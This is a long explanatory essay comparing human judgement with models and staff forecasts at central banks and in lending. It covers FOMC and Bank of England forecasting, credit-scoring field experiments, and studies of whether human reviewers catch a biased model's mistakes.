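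The Romers also found that these departures affected policy. When the FOMC expected more inflation than the staff did, interest rates tended to be higher than one would expect from the staff forecast alone. They suggested that the staff should present policy options with a forecast for each, and that the committee should choose among them without debating the forecasts. That would give the staff considerable authority, because an option's forecast largely determines how attractive it looks. Christina Romer was more cautious about the findings in an interview with the Minneapolis Fed, calling the work a first pass at the topic and mentioning how little data there was.

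### Forecasting the worst case on purpose

The comparison assumes that both sides were trying to be accurate. Ellison and Sargent (2012), in *A Defense of the FOMC*, argue that the numbers the committee publishes describe a worst case. In their account, the staff report what their model implies. The committee suspects that the model is wrong and wants a policy that will work tolerably well even if it is, so it imagines how the economy could develop badly and prepares for that.

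Suppose, for example, that the staff give a 70% chance to inflation of 2% and a 30% chance to inflation of 3%, for an average forecast of 2.3%. A committee that worries about the higher figure might double the odds of 3% inflation, which raises its probability to 46% and the average forecast to about 2.5%. The committee has no information that the staff lack. Its forecast will be less accurate if the staff's model is right, but may still lead to a better decision if the model is wrong.

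Ellison and Sargent's 2009 draft, *A defence of the FOMC*, treats this as a game between the policymaker and an imaginary opponent who distorts the model to do as much harm as possible. A penalty limits the size of the distortions, and a policymaker who trusts the model less sets a lower penalty. Ellison and Sargent simulated this economy and ran the Romers' regression on the results. The staff's forecasts received weights of 1.22 for inflation and 1.02 for unemployment, while the committee's received −0.16 and −0.15. A committee that behaved as they describe would therefore look as useless in the Romers' test as the real one did.

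On average, the FOMC's forecasts were 0.13 percentage points above the staff's for inflation but 0.06 points below for unemployment, so they were not uniformly pessimistic. Ellison and Sargent respond that low unemployment combined with high inflation can signal worse trouble later. Their model reproduces both averages if the committee worries mainly about misreading the current state of the economy and much less about how it will develop from there.

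This shows the explanation is possible, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. Ellison and Sargent had two penalties to adjust and two averages to match, and with other penalties the model predicts unemployment forecasts above the staff's. They also concede that it is debatable whether officials see their work this way. In *Central Bank Forecasting*, Binder and Sekkel (2023) describe a rival explanation by Nunes (2013), who suggested that FOMC members give outside forecasts more weight than accuracy justifies, perhaps to represent a variety of public views. If Ellison and Sargent are right, the Romers' test cannot show whether the committee was able to correct the staff, because the committee was not trying to. It would also mean that people who read the published figures as forecasts were misreading them.

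### Later years and bad times

The committee does better in more recent data. Binder and Wetzel (2018), in *The FOMC versus the staff, revisited*, extended the comparison to 2012 and found that policymakers had improved on the staff's forecasts in the later years. They added more when economic conditions were unfavorable or uncertain. In a passage quoted by The Unassuming Economist (2018), Binder and Wetzel note that judgement can introduce psychological biases but can also make up for a model's limitations, especially when events have no close precedent. A forest that can only repeat inflation rates from its training data has this limitation, so a committee might improve on its forecasts most in a crisis, though there have been few crises to test this on.

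Filippou and colleagues extended the data to 2017 and estimated these weights:

| Outcome | Weight on the staff | Weight on the FOMC |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Unemployment | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| GDP growth | 0.22 | 0.54 |

Taken at face value, the outcomes bore out about 60% of the committee's adjustments to the unemployment forecast and a quarter of those to the inflation forecast. But only the weight on the staff's inflation forecast is statistically distinguishable from zero. The margin of error around the unemployment estimate of 0.61 runs from about −0.2 to 1.4, so the adjustments could have been worthless or too small. Even four decades of data are not enough to tell which, because the committee's forecasts are so similar to the staff's.

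The researchers also counted how often the word "risk" appeared in transcripts of FOMC meetings and in the staff's briefing documents, and added both counts to the regression. It then explained 76% of the variation in unemployment, up from 68%, and 43% of the variation in growth, up from 36%. For inflation, the share stayed at 87%. Extra variables always improve the fit somewhat within the same data, but the count from the meeting transcripts was statistically significant for both unemployment and growth. The members seem to have known things about the economy that their point forecasts left out, and that a bank collecting only those forecasts would have missed.

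The Bank of Canada provides a second comparison. Binder and Sekkel cite a 2020 study by Champagne and co-authors, which found that the bank's Governing Council forecast inflation, but not GDP growth, more accurately than its staff. In the weeks after the staff present their projection, the council receives newer data, an analysis of risks, and surveys of businesses and consumers, so its advantage may come partly from having more time. A fairer test would let the staff update their projection on the day the council finished its own.

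Some of what American policymakers add to the staff's forecasts may come from their own sources. Binder and Sekkel cite work by Ellis and Liu showing that the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks improved on the staff's forecasts of the real economy, while the governors in Washington improved on its inflation forecasts. The presidents hear from businesses in their districts, and other researchers have found that district conditions partly explain why members' forecasts differ.

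### When a second forecast deserves any weight

A little algebra shows why a committee can be reasonably good at forecasting and still add nothing to a model. Let *M* be the typical size of the model's error, *C* the typical size of the committee's, and *r* the correlation between the two errors. The correlation is one if the model and the committee always err together in the same proportion, and zero if their errors are unrelated. Neither forecast is systematically too high or too low. If the committee's forecast receives a weight of *w* and the model's receives 1 − *w*, the squared error of the combination is on average

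(1 − *w*)²*M*² + *w*²*C*² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*rMC*.

This is smallest when

*w* = (*M*² − *rMC*) / (*M*² + *C*² − 2*rMC*).

Suppose the model's typical error is 0.3 percentage points and the committee's is 0.4. With a correlation of 0.2, the numerator is 0.09 − 0.024 = 0.066 and the denominator is 0.25 − 0.048 = 0.202. The committee's forecast therefore gets a weight of 0.33, even though it is less accurate than the model's. The table gives the weights for other correlations.

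| Correlation between the errors | Best weight on the committee | Typical error of the combination |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 0.24 |
| 0.2 | 33% | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 23% | 0.29 |
| 0.75 | 0% | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | −10% | 0.30 |

The weight reaches zero when the correlation equals *M*/*C*, which here is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. Above that it is negative, so the best forecast would move slightly away from the committee's view. The gain from this is so small that in practice the committee's forecast gets no weight.

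The correlation between a committee's error and the model's can easily be 0.75. Suppose the members start from the model's forecast and make adjustments, typically of about 0.26 points, that are unrelated to the model's mistakes. The committee's error is then the model's error plus noise, with a typical size of 0.4 points and a correlation with the model's error of exactly 0.75. Even if the members discussed every adjustment at length, the bank could just as well have used the model's number.

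A committee can still correct a forecast that all its members have read, provided that they know something about where it goes wrong. Suppose the members start from the model's forecast but notice some of its mistakes, which reduces their typical error to 0.25. Even if the correlation is still 0.8, the formula now gives the committee's forecast a weight of 92%.

A bank can check this by comparing its committee's past adjustments with the model's past errors, as the Romers in effect did. In the example with a correlation of 0.8, however, five years of quarterly forecasts would still leave a margin of error of more than 0.5 on either side of the estimated weight, even if each quarter's error were independent of the last. By then the bank will probably have changed the model, and several members may have left the committee.

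### Nine members, one briefing

Institutions often give decisions to a committee because several people are less likely to be wrong than one. This works best when their mistakes are independent and partly cancel out. If *n* equally accurate members have errors that correlate at *r*, their average forecast is only as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent members. For nine members with a correlation of 0.5, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8.

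A shared briefing can produce such a correlation. Suppose each member's typical error is 0.4 points, and that half of its variance comes from the briefing and half from the member's own reasoning. Averaging nine forecasts removes most of the personal errors but none of the error in the briefing. The average still has a typical error of 0.30 points, compared with 0.13 if the nine had been independent. Adding ten more members would raise the equivalent number of independent forecasts only from 1.8 to 1.9, and it would stay below two however large the committee became. Reducing the correlation to 0.2 would raise it to 3.5 with the original nine members.

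If the correlation between members' errors is 0.5, a bank should therefore not treat nine matching forecasts as nine independent confirmations. If the members also used the same language model to prepare their remarks, they would share some errors that would otherwise have been individual. At a correlation of 0.8, nine members provide about as much information as 1.2 independent ones.

These correlations are illustrative. The real ones are difficult to measure because forecasters also make the same mistakes for reasons unrelated to a briefing. For example, no forecast for 2022 could have included a war that began after the forecast was made, and more independent thinking would not have removed that shared error.

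Two studies offer some indirect evidence of shared thinking at the Federal Reserve. According to Binder and Sekkel, FOMC members' forecasts differ less from one another than those of professional forecasters do. Filippou and colleagues found that the committee's discussions of inflation, growth and unemployment became more similar to the staff's text between 1979 and 2017, although they diverged during the 2008–2009 financial crisis. The members may have relied more on the staff over time, or members and staff may have learned the same economics.

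Members also differ in ways that do not come from their briefings. Binder and Sekkel cite research linking FOMC members' forecasts to the inflation they have lived through. A member who remembers the 1970s may overestimate the danger of inflation, while a colleague who does not remember them will probably make a different mistake. Having different mistakes is useful when the bank averages members' views.

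### The Bank of England after Bernanke

In July 2023, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His review, *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024), examined how the forecast could better help the Bank make decisions and explain them to the public. The Bank's Monetary Policy Committee (MPC) sets interest rates and takes responsibility for the published forecast.

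Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?* quotes Bernanke as finding "significant shortcomings" in the Bank of England's most important model and describing the Bank's systems as "complicated and unwieldy". His recommendations, reprinted in *The Bernanke Review into the Bank of England's forecast process*, include more staff time for maintaining models, and replacing or at least thoroughly revamping COMPASS, the Bank's macroeconomic model.

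Better models would not remove the need for judgement. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025), which takes up themes from the review, stresses the importance of judgement because forecasting is so difficult, and recommends using several forecasts instead of one. In *Beyond the Numbers*, Kourentzes and Fildes also recommend using several, including machine-learning forecasts, because different kinds of model fail in different ways. In terms of the formula above, they want forecasts whose errors have a low correlation. They also warn that judgement can introduce bias even before any policy aim has influenced the forecast. They point to experiments and field data from other settings, which show forecasters giving the wrong weight to the information they have.

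Mixing models and judgement also made the Bank's forecast hard to interpret. According to Central Banking, the published numbers combined the staff's projections with the views of MPC members, so potentially nobody believed in the result. Errors in such a forecast are also hard to learn from, because they could come from the model, the staff's adjustments or the committee's. Bernanke recommended that the staff highlight significant errors and trace their sources. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), published in January, cites this recommendation and evaluates the Bank's past forecasts.

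Outsiders still cannot repeat the Romers' test at the Bank of England because, as Binder and Sekkel explain, the Bank does not release any independent forecast its staff may produce. In their summary of reactions to the Bernanke review, Aikman and Barwell (2026) list whether to give the staff ownership of the forecast among the questions Bernanke left open. Publishing the staff's forecast, even five years later, would let researchers find out what the MPC adds.

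The most visible change concerns scenarios, which Bernanke wanted the Bank of England to use more. He also wanted it to retire the fan chart, its long-standing way of presenting a density forecast. The February 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* still contained a central projection, which it called a reasonable baseline for how the majority of the MPC saw the economy if certain risks did not materialise. In April, with the conflict in the Middle East making energy prices highly uncertain, the next report set out three scenarios. Alan Taylor remarked in *Central reservations* that it contained nothing one could call a central forecast. The July report again had a central projection, alongside scenarios and model-based simulations of policy.

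The committee's process has changed too. Continuum Economics' *Implementing Bernanke Report Already Underway But Still a Long Way to Go* describes a plan to give the MPC more time to discuss how the outlook could differ from the forecast. The Bank has also simulated what would happen if it set policy for one case and another turned out to be true. This is close to what Ellison and Sargent think the FOMC was doing, except that the Bank does it openly and keeps it separate from the forecast.

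Scenarios make it harder for members to settle on a single number, but someone still has to choose which scenarios to use. Kourentzes and Fildes point out that forecasters don't agree on how to construct scenarios or even on what a set of them represents, and that a poor set may only reinforce existing beliefs. Scenarios are also difficult to check afterwards. If the Bank publishes three paths without probabilities and inflation follows the middle one, that is weak evidence about whether the Bank understood the risks.

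### What the committee decides besides the forecast

A committee that never improved a forecast would still have to choose a policy. At the meeting that ended on 29 July 2026, six members of the MPC voted to keep the Bank's interest rate at 3.75% and three voted to raise it to 4%. A more accurate forecast might still have left them divided, because people who agree on the probabilities can disagree about which mistake would be worse.

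Suppose two members both see a 25% chance that high inflation will persist unless the bank raises its rate, and that an unnecessary rise would do 1 unit of harm. One member thinks that failing to make a necessary rise would do 2 units, so she would raise the rate only if the chance were above 1/(1 + 2), or 33%. Her colleague thinks it would do 4 units, which puts his threshold at 20%. She votes to hold and he votes to raise. They disagree about how much unemployment is worth risking to avoid inflation, which no forecast can settle. Kourentzes and Fildes note that stock control has a formula that turns forecasts into orders and makes attitudes to risk explicit. Central banks have no such formula, so their members have to debate how much risk to accept.

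Values may explain less of the disagreement than this example suggests. The University of Texas at Austin's *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (2025) describes a working paper that coded thousands of justifications given by Federal Reserve policymakers. It found that they disagreed mainly about how strongly interest rates affect prices as opposed to output and jobs, and much less about their stated objectives or the information they had. People sometimes present a preference as a belief about the economy, so stated objectives may understate how far their values differ. But if the finding is right, it is a serious problem for the Romers' proposal. Any model that forecasts the results of each policy option contains an assumption about how strongly interest rates work, so a committee that accepted the forecasts without debate would also be accepting that assumption, which is what its members disagree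 about.

Committee members, like the staff, may also know things that are not yet in the data, such as a large employer's plan to close a plant. In principle, this information should make the forecast more accurate. But it may concern events so rare that decades of data would not show the improvement, or it may change the vote without anyone revising the forecast.

The committee also has to defend its decision in public. Vincent Reinhart, a former director of monetary affairs at the Federal Reserve, said in a reply to the Romers, quoted by Ellison and Sargent, that policymakers work in a political system that holds them accountable for outcomes. He added that "they can be bad forecasters and good policymakers" if their different views of the outlook inform the choice. A member who raises borrowing costs for millions of households owes them reasons they can examine and reject. She cannot give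 those reasons if she knows only that the model has usually been right.

The need to justify policy can, however, make the published forecast less informative. Goodhart and Pradhan (2025), in *A snapshot of Central Bank (two-year) forecasting*, observe that central banks normally set policy so that inflation will reach its target within two years. A bank that forecast anything very different at that horizon would be admitting that its policy was wrong. Its forecast is therefore partly a statement of confidence in its decision, and a machine-learning model whose forecasts don't have to justify a policy might well be more accurate. To compare the committee fairly with such a model, a bank would need to know what each member privately expected. The Federal Reserve publishes something fairly close to this, releasing participants' individual projections after five years and their names after ten.

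## How does a score change what a credit committee does?

Unlike rate-setting committees, lenders handle enough similar cases to measure a score's influence by experiment. BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans to very small businesses, ran such an experiment in eight branches when it introduced credit scoring in late 2010. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) found that the bank's credit committees worked harder and passed fewer cases to their superiors, and that most of this change came before they had seen an applicant's score.

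The score was a conventional statistical estimate of default risk, not the output of a machine-learning model. A consulting firm fitted it to the bank's past loans, using facts such as the applicant's age and late payments along with the loan officer's impressions of the business. Loan officers had collected all of this information, so a committee could in principle have worked out the risk from the file.

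### The trial in Colombia

BancaMia's customers rarely have audited accounts, so a loan officer visits the business and collects figures that nobody else can easily check. At a small restaurant, she might count the tables served at lunch and multiply by the average price of a meal. She then takes the application to a committee that includes her branch manager and one or two credit specialists. If the committee cannot decide, it sends her back for more information or refers the case to a regional manager, whose basic wage is four to eight times hers. The committee members' bonuses depend on the branch's loans, regardless of who approved them, so they lose nothing by passing a difficult case upwards.

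The trial lasted four months. When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant in the room used a random number generator to assign the application to one of three groups. In the first, the committee never saw a score. In the second, it had the score from the start. In the third, it first made a non-binding decision without the score, knowing that it would see the score immediately afterward and could then revise its decision.

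| | No score | Score from the start | Score after a first decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 335 | 563 | 523 |
| Average time spent | 4.7 minutes | 5.1 minutes | 5.4 minutes |
| Committee approved or rejected | 89% | 93% | 94% before the score, 95% after |
| Issued loans in default after a year | 9.5% | 8.8% | 8.9% |

After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar estimate that scores reduced the share of cases the committees left undecided by 4.6 percentage points, from 11% to about 6%. Referrals to the regional manager fell by 2.3 points, or almost half, and requests for more information fell by 1.7 points. The committees also spent about 45 seconds longer on each application, an increase of 16%. The extra time and the extra decisions came mainly on larger loans, which committees find harder to judge.

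In Aghion and Tirole's terms, some real authority moved down from the regional manager to the committee. The bank issued about as many loans as before, but the committee, whose members had met the borrower or sat with a colleague who had, decided more of them.

### Deciding before the score arrives

Committees that were expecting a score but had not yet seen it decided about as many cases as committees that had one from the start. Compared with committees that received no scores, the adjusted increase was 3.9 points for the first group and 3.8 points for the second. After the first group saw the score, its increase rose to 5.2 points. Paravisini and Schoar conclude that about 75% of the effect in that group (3.9 out of 5.2) came before the committees learned anything from the score. The exact share is uncertain because the margin of error around the 3.9 points is nearly as large as the estimate.

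The committees' changes of mind are better evidence. After seeing the score, they kept 515 of their 523 first decisions. They approved seven applications that they had meant to refer to the manager, and referred one that they had meant to approve. They never switched between approval and rejection, and the average amount they approved hardly changed. If they had wanted the score only for its information, they would have done best to wait for it. Nothing depended on the first decision, so they could have given any answer at first, done their thinking once they had the score, and then revised many of their answers.

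Expecting a score may have changed how the members wanted to look to one another. An earlier draft, *The Incentive Effect of IT* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2013), suggests that it becomes embarrassing to refer an easy case to the boss when everyone will soon see that it was easy. A loan officer may also hesitate to exaggerate the prospects of a friend's business. And a score can make a committee more willing to decide a difficult case, because its members can point to the score if the borrower defaults. The trial cannot separate these motives, but it does rule out a direct effect through pay, since the bank did not tie bonuses to the scores.

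Another possibility is that the committees approved more readily because they expected the score to catch any serious mistake. They withdrew only one of 483 first approvals, which would be expected if the scores rarely gave cause for alarm, but also if members had stopped paying attention by the time they saw the score. The extra time they spent counts against this explanation, though the timings do not separate the minutes before the score from those after it.

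Athey and her colleagues predict that people will put in less effort when they work with a better AI, but the committees in this trial put in more. One reason may be that the score could not do their main job, which was to set the amount and length of the loan. Committees that worked without scores usually changed the amount the borrower had asked for. They rejected only one of the 298 applications they decided, so anyone who looked only at approvals would have concluded that they were rubber-stamping their loan officers. The score estimated risk but did not propose an amount. A model that did both might have left the committees with much less to discuss.

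In the first month, committees with scores decided about 8 percentage points more of their cases than committees without them, but by the third month the committees without scores had caught up. Paravisini and Schoar think that members had learned to estimate the score from the file. The trial therefore probably understates the effect of introducing scores. Any bank that withholds a score in some cases to measure its influence faces the same problem, since officers who have seen enough scores can guess the missing ones. Guessing would be harder with a model that uses thousands of variables, but officers could still learn what kind of applicant it tends to favor.

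### Whether the loans were better

The evidence on profits is weaker than the evidence on effort. Among the applications in the trial, scores had no statistically significant effect on loan size or defaults. Because the groups had become so similar, Paravisini and Schoar also compared the eight trial branches with eight similar branches that had no scores. Default rates in the trial branches were 1.2 percentage points lower, against a base of 9.5%, and the return on lending was 1.5 points higher. Both estimates are borderline significant, and chance events at individual branches can distort a comparison of sixteen branches more than one of 1,400 applications.

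The profit result is also newer than Paravisini and Schoar's 2013 draft, in which scores had no effect on average loan size or default and improved lending only by making returns vary less from one loan to another. The findings on effort and on the expectation of a score appear in both versions. The branch comparison suggests that committees had not started to ignore what they knew about borrowers in order to follow the score, since that would probably have led to worse loans.

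### A slider for an AI model's credit limits

BancaMia's committees had the same information as the score. But when a lender buys a machine-learning model, the model may use data the lender's officers have never seen, and the officers may know things about a customer that aren't in any database. *Machine plus man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2020) tested what happens when such lenders get more freedom to depart from the model.

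The lenders in the study were companies that supply goods and let customers pay later, which economists call trade credit. They subscribed to Credit2B, a platform whose neural network predicts which customers will pay late and recommends a credit limit for each. Many subscribers had to include the platform's report when they sought internal approval for a loan, which made it awkward to lend a different amount. In November 2018, the researchers gave a random half of 428 lenders a slider, initially set at the recommended limit, which they could move to reflect their own knowledge. Moving it changed the report itself, which made it easier to get a different amount approved.

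According to the draft with the detailed results, *Machine + Man* (Costello, Down and Mehta, 2019), the gap between actual lending and the recommended limit grew by 18% more among lenders with the slider than in the control group. Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer large increases, mostly moving credit from the safest customers to ones the model rated lower. Yet over the next two months, late payments fell by 13% more than in the control group, and the customers' average credit score rose by two to three points more on a 100-point scale.

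The improvement came mainly from private companies with no social media accounts. For listed companies and private companies that used social media, lenders with the slider did no better than the control group. Costello and colleagues take this to mean that relationships still matter where public information is scarce, and that when enough information about a customer is online, a model can replace much of what lenders used to learn in person.

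Lenders also used the slider to win business. With customers that many suppliers were competing for, they departed further from the recommended limit and had worse payment results than the control group, but their future orders grew by 68% more, a surprisingly large difference for so short a period. The researchers could not trace the orders to the customers who had received more credit. If the extra credit did bring in orders, a supplier might reasonably accept some late payments in exchange for sales, which a model trained only to predict late payment would not recommend.

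Sutherland (2020), in *Technology is changing lending*, questions whether private knowledge explains the results. The additional departures from the model were concentrated on newer customers, about whom a lender has had less time to learn, and appeared larger for listed companies than for private ones. Costello and her colleagues reply that lenders investigate new customers closely, while the model has little payment history for them. Sutherland also suggests that the slider may have worked partly by drawing attention to the credit limits, since lenders who got the slider also received an email, a webinar and a banner on their home page, and the control group did not. A third group with the reminders but no slider would have helped to separate the effect of attention from that of private knowledge.

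The experiment shows the effect of somewhat more discretion in short-term trade credit. It did not compare people with a machine, because all the lenders could depart from the model to some degree. Across the sample, the amount lent differed from the recommended limit by an average of 62%. Credit2B did not save the slider adjustments, so the researchers had to infer them from the amounts lent.

### When an override pays

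Some managers take little notice of a model. *Managers versus Machines* (Harding and Vasconcelos, 2022) cites work by Carter and Hersh at a large bank, where most managers did not change their beliefs about loans after seeing an algorithm's findings. The managers may have been stubborn, or they may have had good reasons. An override rate cannot distinguish the two, because the value of an override depends on which cases an officer chooses to override.

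Suppose, as in the earlier example of the cautious loan officer, that refusing a good borrower costs the bank 1 and lending to a defaulter costs 9. A model recommends refusing 100 applicants, of whom 15 would default. An officer who approves 20 of them at random can expect three defaults, so the bank gains 17, loses 27 and ends up 10 worse off. If she instead chooses 20 using information the model lacks, and only one defaults, the bank gains 19, loses 9 and ends up 10 better off, although she has overridden the model just as often. If she approved all 100, the bank would lose 50.

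In Tian Lu's field experiment with loan officers, *The Power of Disagreement*, people improved on an already very accurate algorithm by correcting a fairly small number of mistakes, as Lu explains in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). Too much disagreement made decisions worse. The experiment varied whether officers could see the main factors behind a recommendation. Officers who saw them did not disagree much more often, but they chose their overrides better because they could spot recommendations whose stated reasons did not fit together. For example, an officer might question a recommended refusal if the model listed a clean repayment record among the main factors. The overrides reduced wrongful rejections without significantly increasing bad loans.

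At a lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, loan officers routinely override an AI model's recommendations. From 2021 to the middle of 2023, the model decided every application. Regulators had capped interest rates, so the model could no longer offset risk by charging risky borrowers more, and it rejected so many applicants that the company hired loan officers to make the final decision. The model now analyzes over 20,000 variables and recommends whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then talks to the applicant online for about half an hour and decides.

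Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied about 18,500 loans that these officers approved in 2024. The model had recommended refusing 61% of them. The officers were certainly not just following the model, but the company had brought them in to lend more, and the figure leaves out every application they rejected. The officers also lent larger amounts than the model recommended, at lower rates and for longer. Chen and colleagues estimate that the officers' terms were more profitable than the model's for 52% of the loans, but a few large losses left their average profit below the model's by 0.5% of the amount lent.

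That average is a poor guide to whether the company should have followed the model, because the researchers had to assume how borrowers would have behaved on terms they never received. For loans the model would have refused, they also compared the officers' terms with the terms the model had attached to its refusal, rather than with making no loan. The differences between individual loans are more useful, and the table converts them into percentages of the amount lent.

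| Circumstance | Associated difference in the officer's contribution to profit |
|---|---|
| Officer used information from outside the model | +0.2 to +0.9 |
| Personal ties, or pressure to meet targets | −0.6 to −1.1 |
| Complex application or unfamiliar industry | −0.7 to −1.4 |
| Busy hours, or the half-hour before dinner | −0.2 to −0.4 |

The officers included the outside information in their written comments. One wrote that a borrower's son was willing to help pay the interest, and another that a construction firm collected its bills on time. Such knowledge helped most when an officer overrode a recommended refusal. Tiredness and complexity also did the most harm in those cases, because an officer who departs from the model has to rely more on her own reasoning.

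It can be hard to tell useful knowledge from favoritism. Chen and colleagues treat a recommendation from an officer's acquaintance as information, and a personal connection between officer and borrower as a conflict of interest. Recommendations were associated with better results and personal connections with worse ones. An officer who approves a cousin's friend may know that the friend is reliable, or may only want to please the cousin. Her comment in the file could be the same in both cases, so a bank that wants to tell them apart has to look at how her past approvals of this kind turned out.

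How a bank judges its staff can influence the direction of their overrides. The Chinese officers had approval targets and did worse when they had fallen behind their colleagues or when the week was about to end. In July 2024, the company began to give explicit weight to defaults when it evaluated the officers. After that, outside information added more to profits and most conflicts of interest did less harm, but complexity and tiredness did more. At the large American bank that Harding and Vasconcelos examined, by contrast, managers were accountable for the risk they took on, while separate loan officers had to bring in business. The managers reviewed ratings from a conventional scorecard and, when they changed one, usually moved it towards higher risk.

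Many of the managers' changes to the scorecard's ratings may have needed no special knowledge. Harding and Vasconcelos trained programs on 37,449 ratings from 2010 to 2018 and could predict the managers' final rating with more than 95% accuracy from data the bank already held. Some of that accuracy may come from the bank having rated the same customers many times. But if a program can predict an adjustment from the bank's own data, the bank can test the adjustment and, if it works, build it into the scorecard. Adjustments also varied with the manager who handled the file, so unless managers specialized in different kinds of borrower, a company's rating depended partly on which manager it was assigned. The researchers could not test whether the managers' ratings were better than the scorecard's because there were too few defaults.

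### Which cases should go to a person?

Banks often use a model to decide the clear cases and send the doubtful ones to people. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview study by a Berlin internet research institute, describes this arrangement in German banks, most of which still use fixed rules instead of machine learning. A green signal means approval, red means rejection, and yellow sends the application to a risk analyst. The analyst can consider circumstances the rules handle badly, such as a temporary drop in income during parental leave.

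People do not always judge doubtful cases better than an algorithm does. In *Rise of the Machines*, Jansen, Nguyen and Shams ran a randomized experiment in car lending and found that algorithmic decisions produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human ones. People and the algorithm did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse on risky and complex ones, which a bank would be most inclined to send to a person. They did especially badly where they were likely to have a conflict of interest.

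These results fit with the Chinese and trade-credit studies if we distinguish between the reasons a case is difficult. A tired officer will probably do worse than a program on a file with too many figures that interact in complicated ways. But if the file lacks something important, she can call the customer and find out. A bank could therefore send people the applications where they are likely to learn something new, such as those from firms with little public information, and give them time to do it. A yellow signal that depends only on how close the score is to the cut-off does not identify these applications.

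The committee also doesn't review applications that the system marks red. One adviser told HIIG that he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on leave, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. If he had accepted his first impression, the application would not have reached anyone with the power to approve it. HIIG also found that some employees did not know whether their system used AI or fixed rules, which makes it difficult for them to judge which rejections to raise with a caseworker.

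## Do human reviewers catch a model's mistakes?

Human review protects an applicant only if the reviewer can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, bankers and recruiters followed a discriminatory model just as often as a fair one. Child-welfare workers in an American county, however, were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong. The two groups differed in many ways, but the most important difference was probably what they could see besides the model's output.

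### Bankers and recruiters with a biased model

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, ran the experiment in 2023, and *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. In February of that year, 528 people in Italy and Germany played the part of applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for doing a job. They also received a loan of 100 tokens, worth €4.30, which grew to 300, and were free to choose how much to repay. On average they repaid 108 tokens.

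The researchers used these results to train random forests, the same type of model as the ECB's inflation forecaster, to predict which applicants would do best. The "generic" version used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, according to *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which reduced accuracy on loans from 92% to 85%. The generic version strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

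That summer, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, twelve times. Recruiters earned more if the person they hired solved more sums, and bankers earned more if their borrower repaid more. About a third decided without a model, a third saw the fair model's grades and a third saw the generic model's. The grades covered each characteristic and the applicant overall. The researchers warned people using the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

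Published accounts differ on how often the professionals took the model's advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a 2024 conference abstract by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that they did so in 55% of cases, while the EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) reports that they "largely ignored AI advice". Both can be right. According to the full report, people followed even the model's strongest recommendations only 55% of the time. With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the grades would have picked the favored one about half the time. The same 55% would result if people followed the model in one choice out of ten and tossed a coin for the other nine (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.55).

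Bankers got back less money by overriding the models than they would have by following them. Those advised by the generic model got back 110 tokens per loan, but would have got back 120 if they had always followed it. Those advised by the fair model got back 107 and would have got back 115. Bankers without a model got back 109, which was no better than choosing at random. The comparison probably overstates the models' performance, because the researchers had trained them on the same pool of applicants that the bankers chose from.

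The researchers had expected people to follow the fair model more often than the generic one, but found no difference. Participants also rated the two models as equally fair, despite the warning. Those who said they had relied on the model were no more likely to have followed it, so a bank may learn very little by asking its officers how much they rely on a score.

The generic model still changed whom people chose. Without a model, the professionals as a whole favored women and Germans, although the bankers showed no bias by gender or nationality. With the generic model, participants chose Italians less often. Its effect on how often they chose women is less clear. The conference paper reports that the preference for women turned into discrimination against them. The detailed results in the full report support a more cautious claim. Both models reduced the bias against men, and the generic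 one reversed it among male participants. With the fair model, German participants still preferred Germans, even though the model gave nationality no weight.

No one could notice a shift of five percentage points in a single file, but over 1,000 choices between applicants with very different grades, it would make 50 more of them match the model's recommendation. The professionals missed most of the benefit of good advice and still passed on some of the bias in bad advice. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

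That conclusion fits the experiment, but repaying tokens in a game is very different from repaying a mortgage. The professionals had no payment history to read and nobody to call. They saw the same characteristics that the generic model used, so they had almost no other information with which to check its grades. They also never learned how their choices had turned out. In interviews with 13 of them, participants complained about this lack of feedback and asked for clearer guidance on when to override. They generally saw their role as representing their employer's view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, even when these conflicted with their own idea of fairness.

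### Can a reviewer make a bad model acceptable?

Two American experiments had already cast doubt on how well people use risk scores. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) describes how lay people predicted whether borrowers would default and whether criminal defendants would break the terms of their release. The researchers built machine-learning models for both tasks and tried several ways of presenting the estimates. Nearly all of these made people's predictions more accurate, but people could not judge their own accuracy or the model's with any of them, or rely on the model more when it was performing well.

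A more accurate prediction does not always lead to a better decision. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, had 2,140 lay participants make simulated decisions, some of them about government loans for home improvements. Among participants who believed an applicant was equally risky, those who had seen an algorithm's risk score were more likely to refuse the loan. This change in attitude reduced the aid participants granted by 8.3%.

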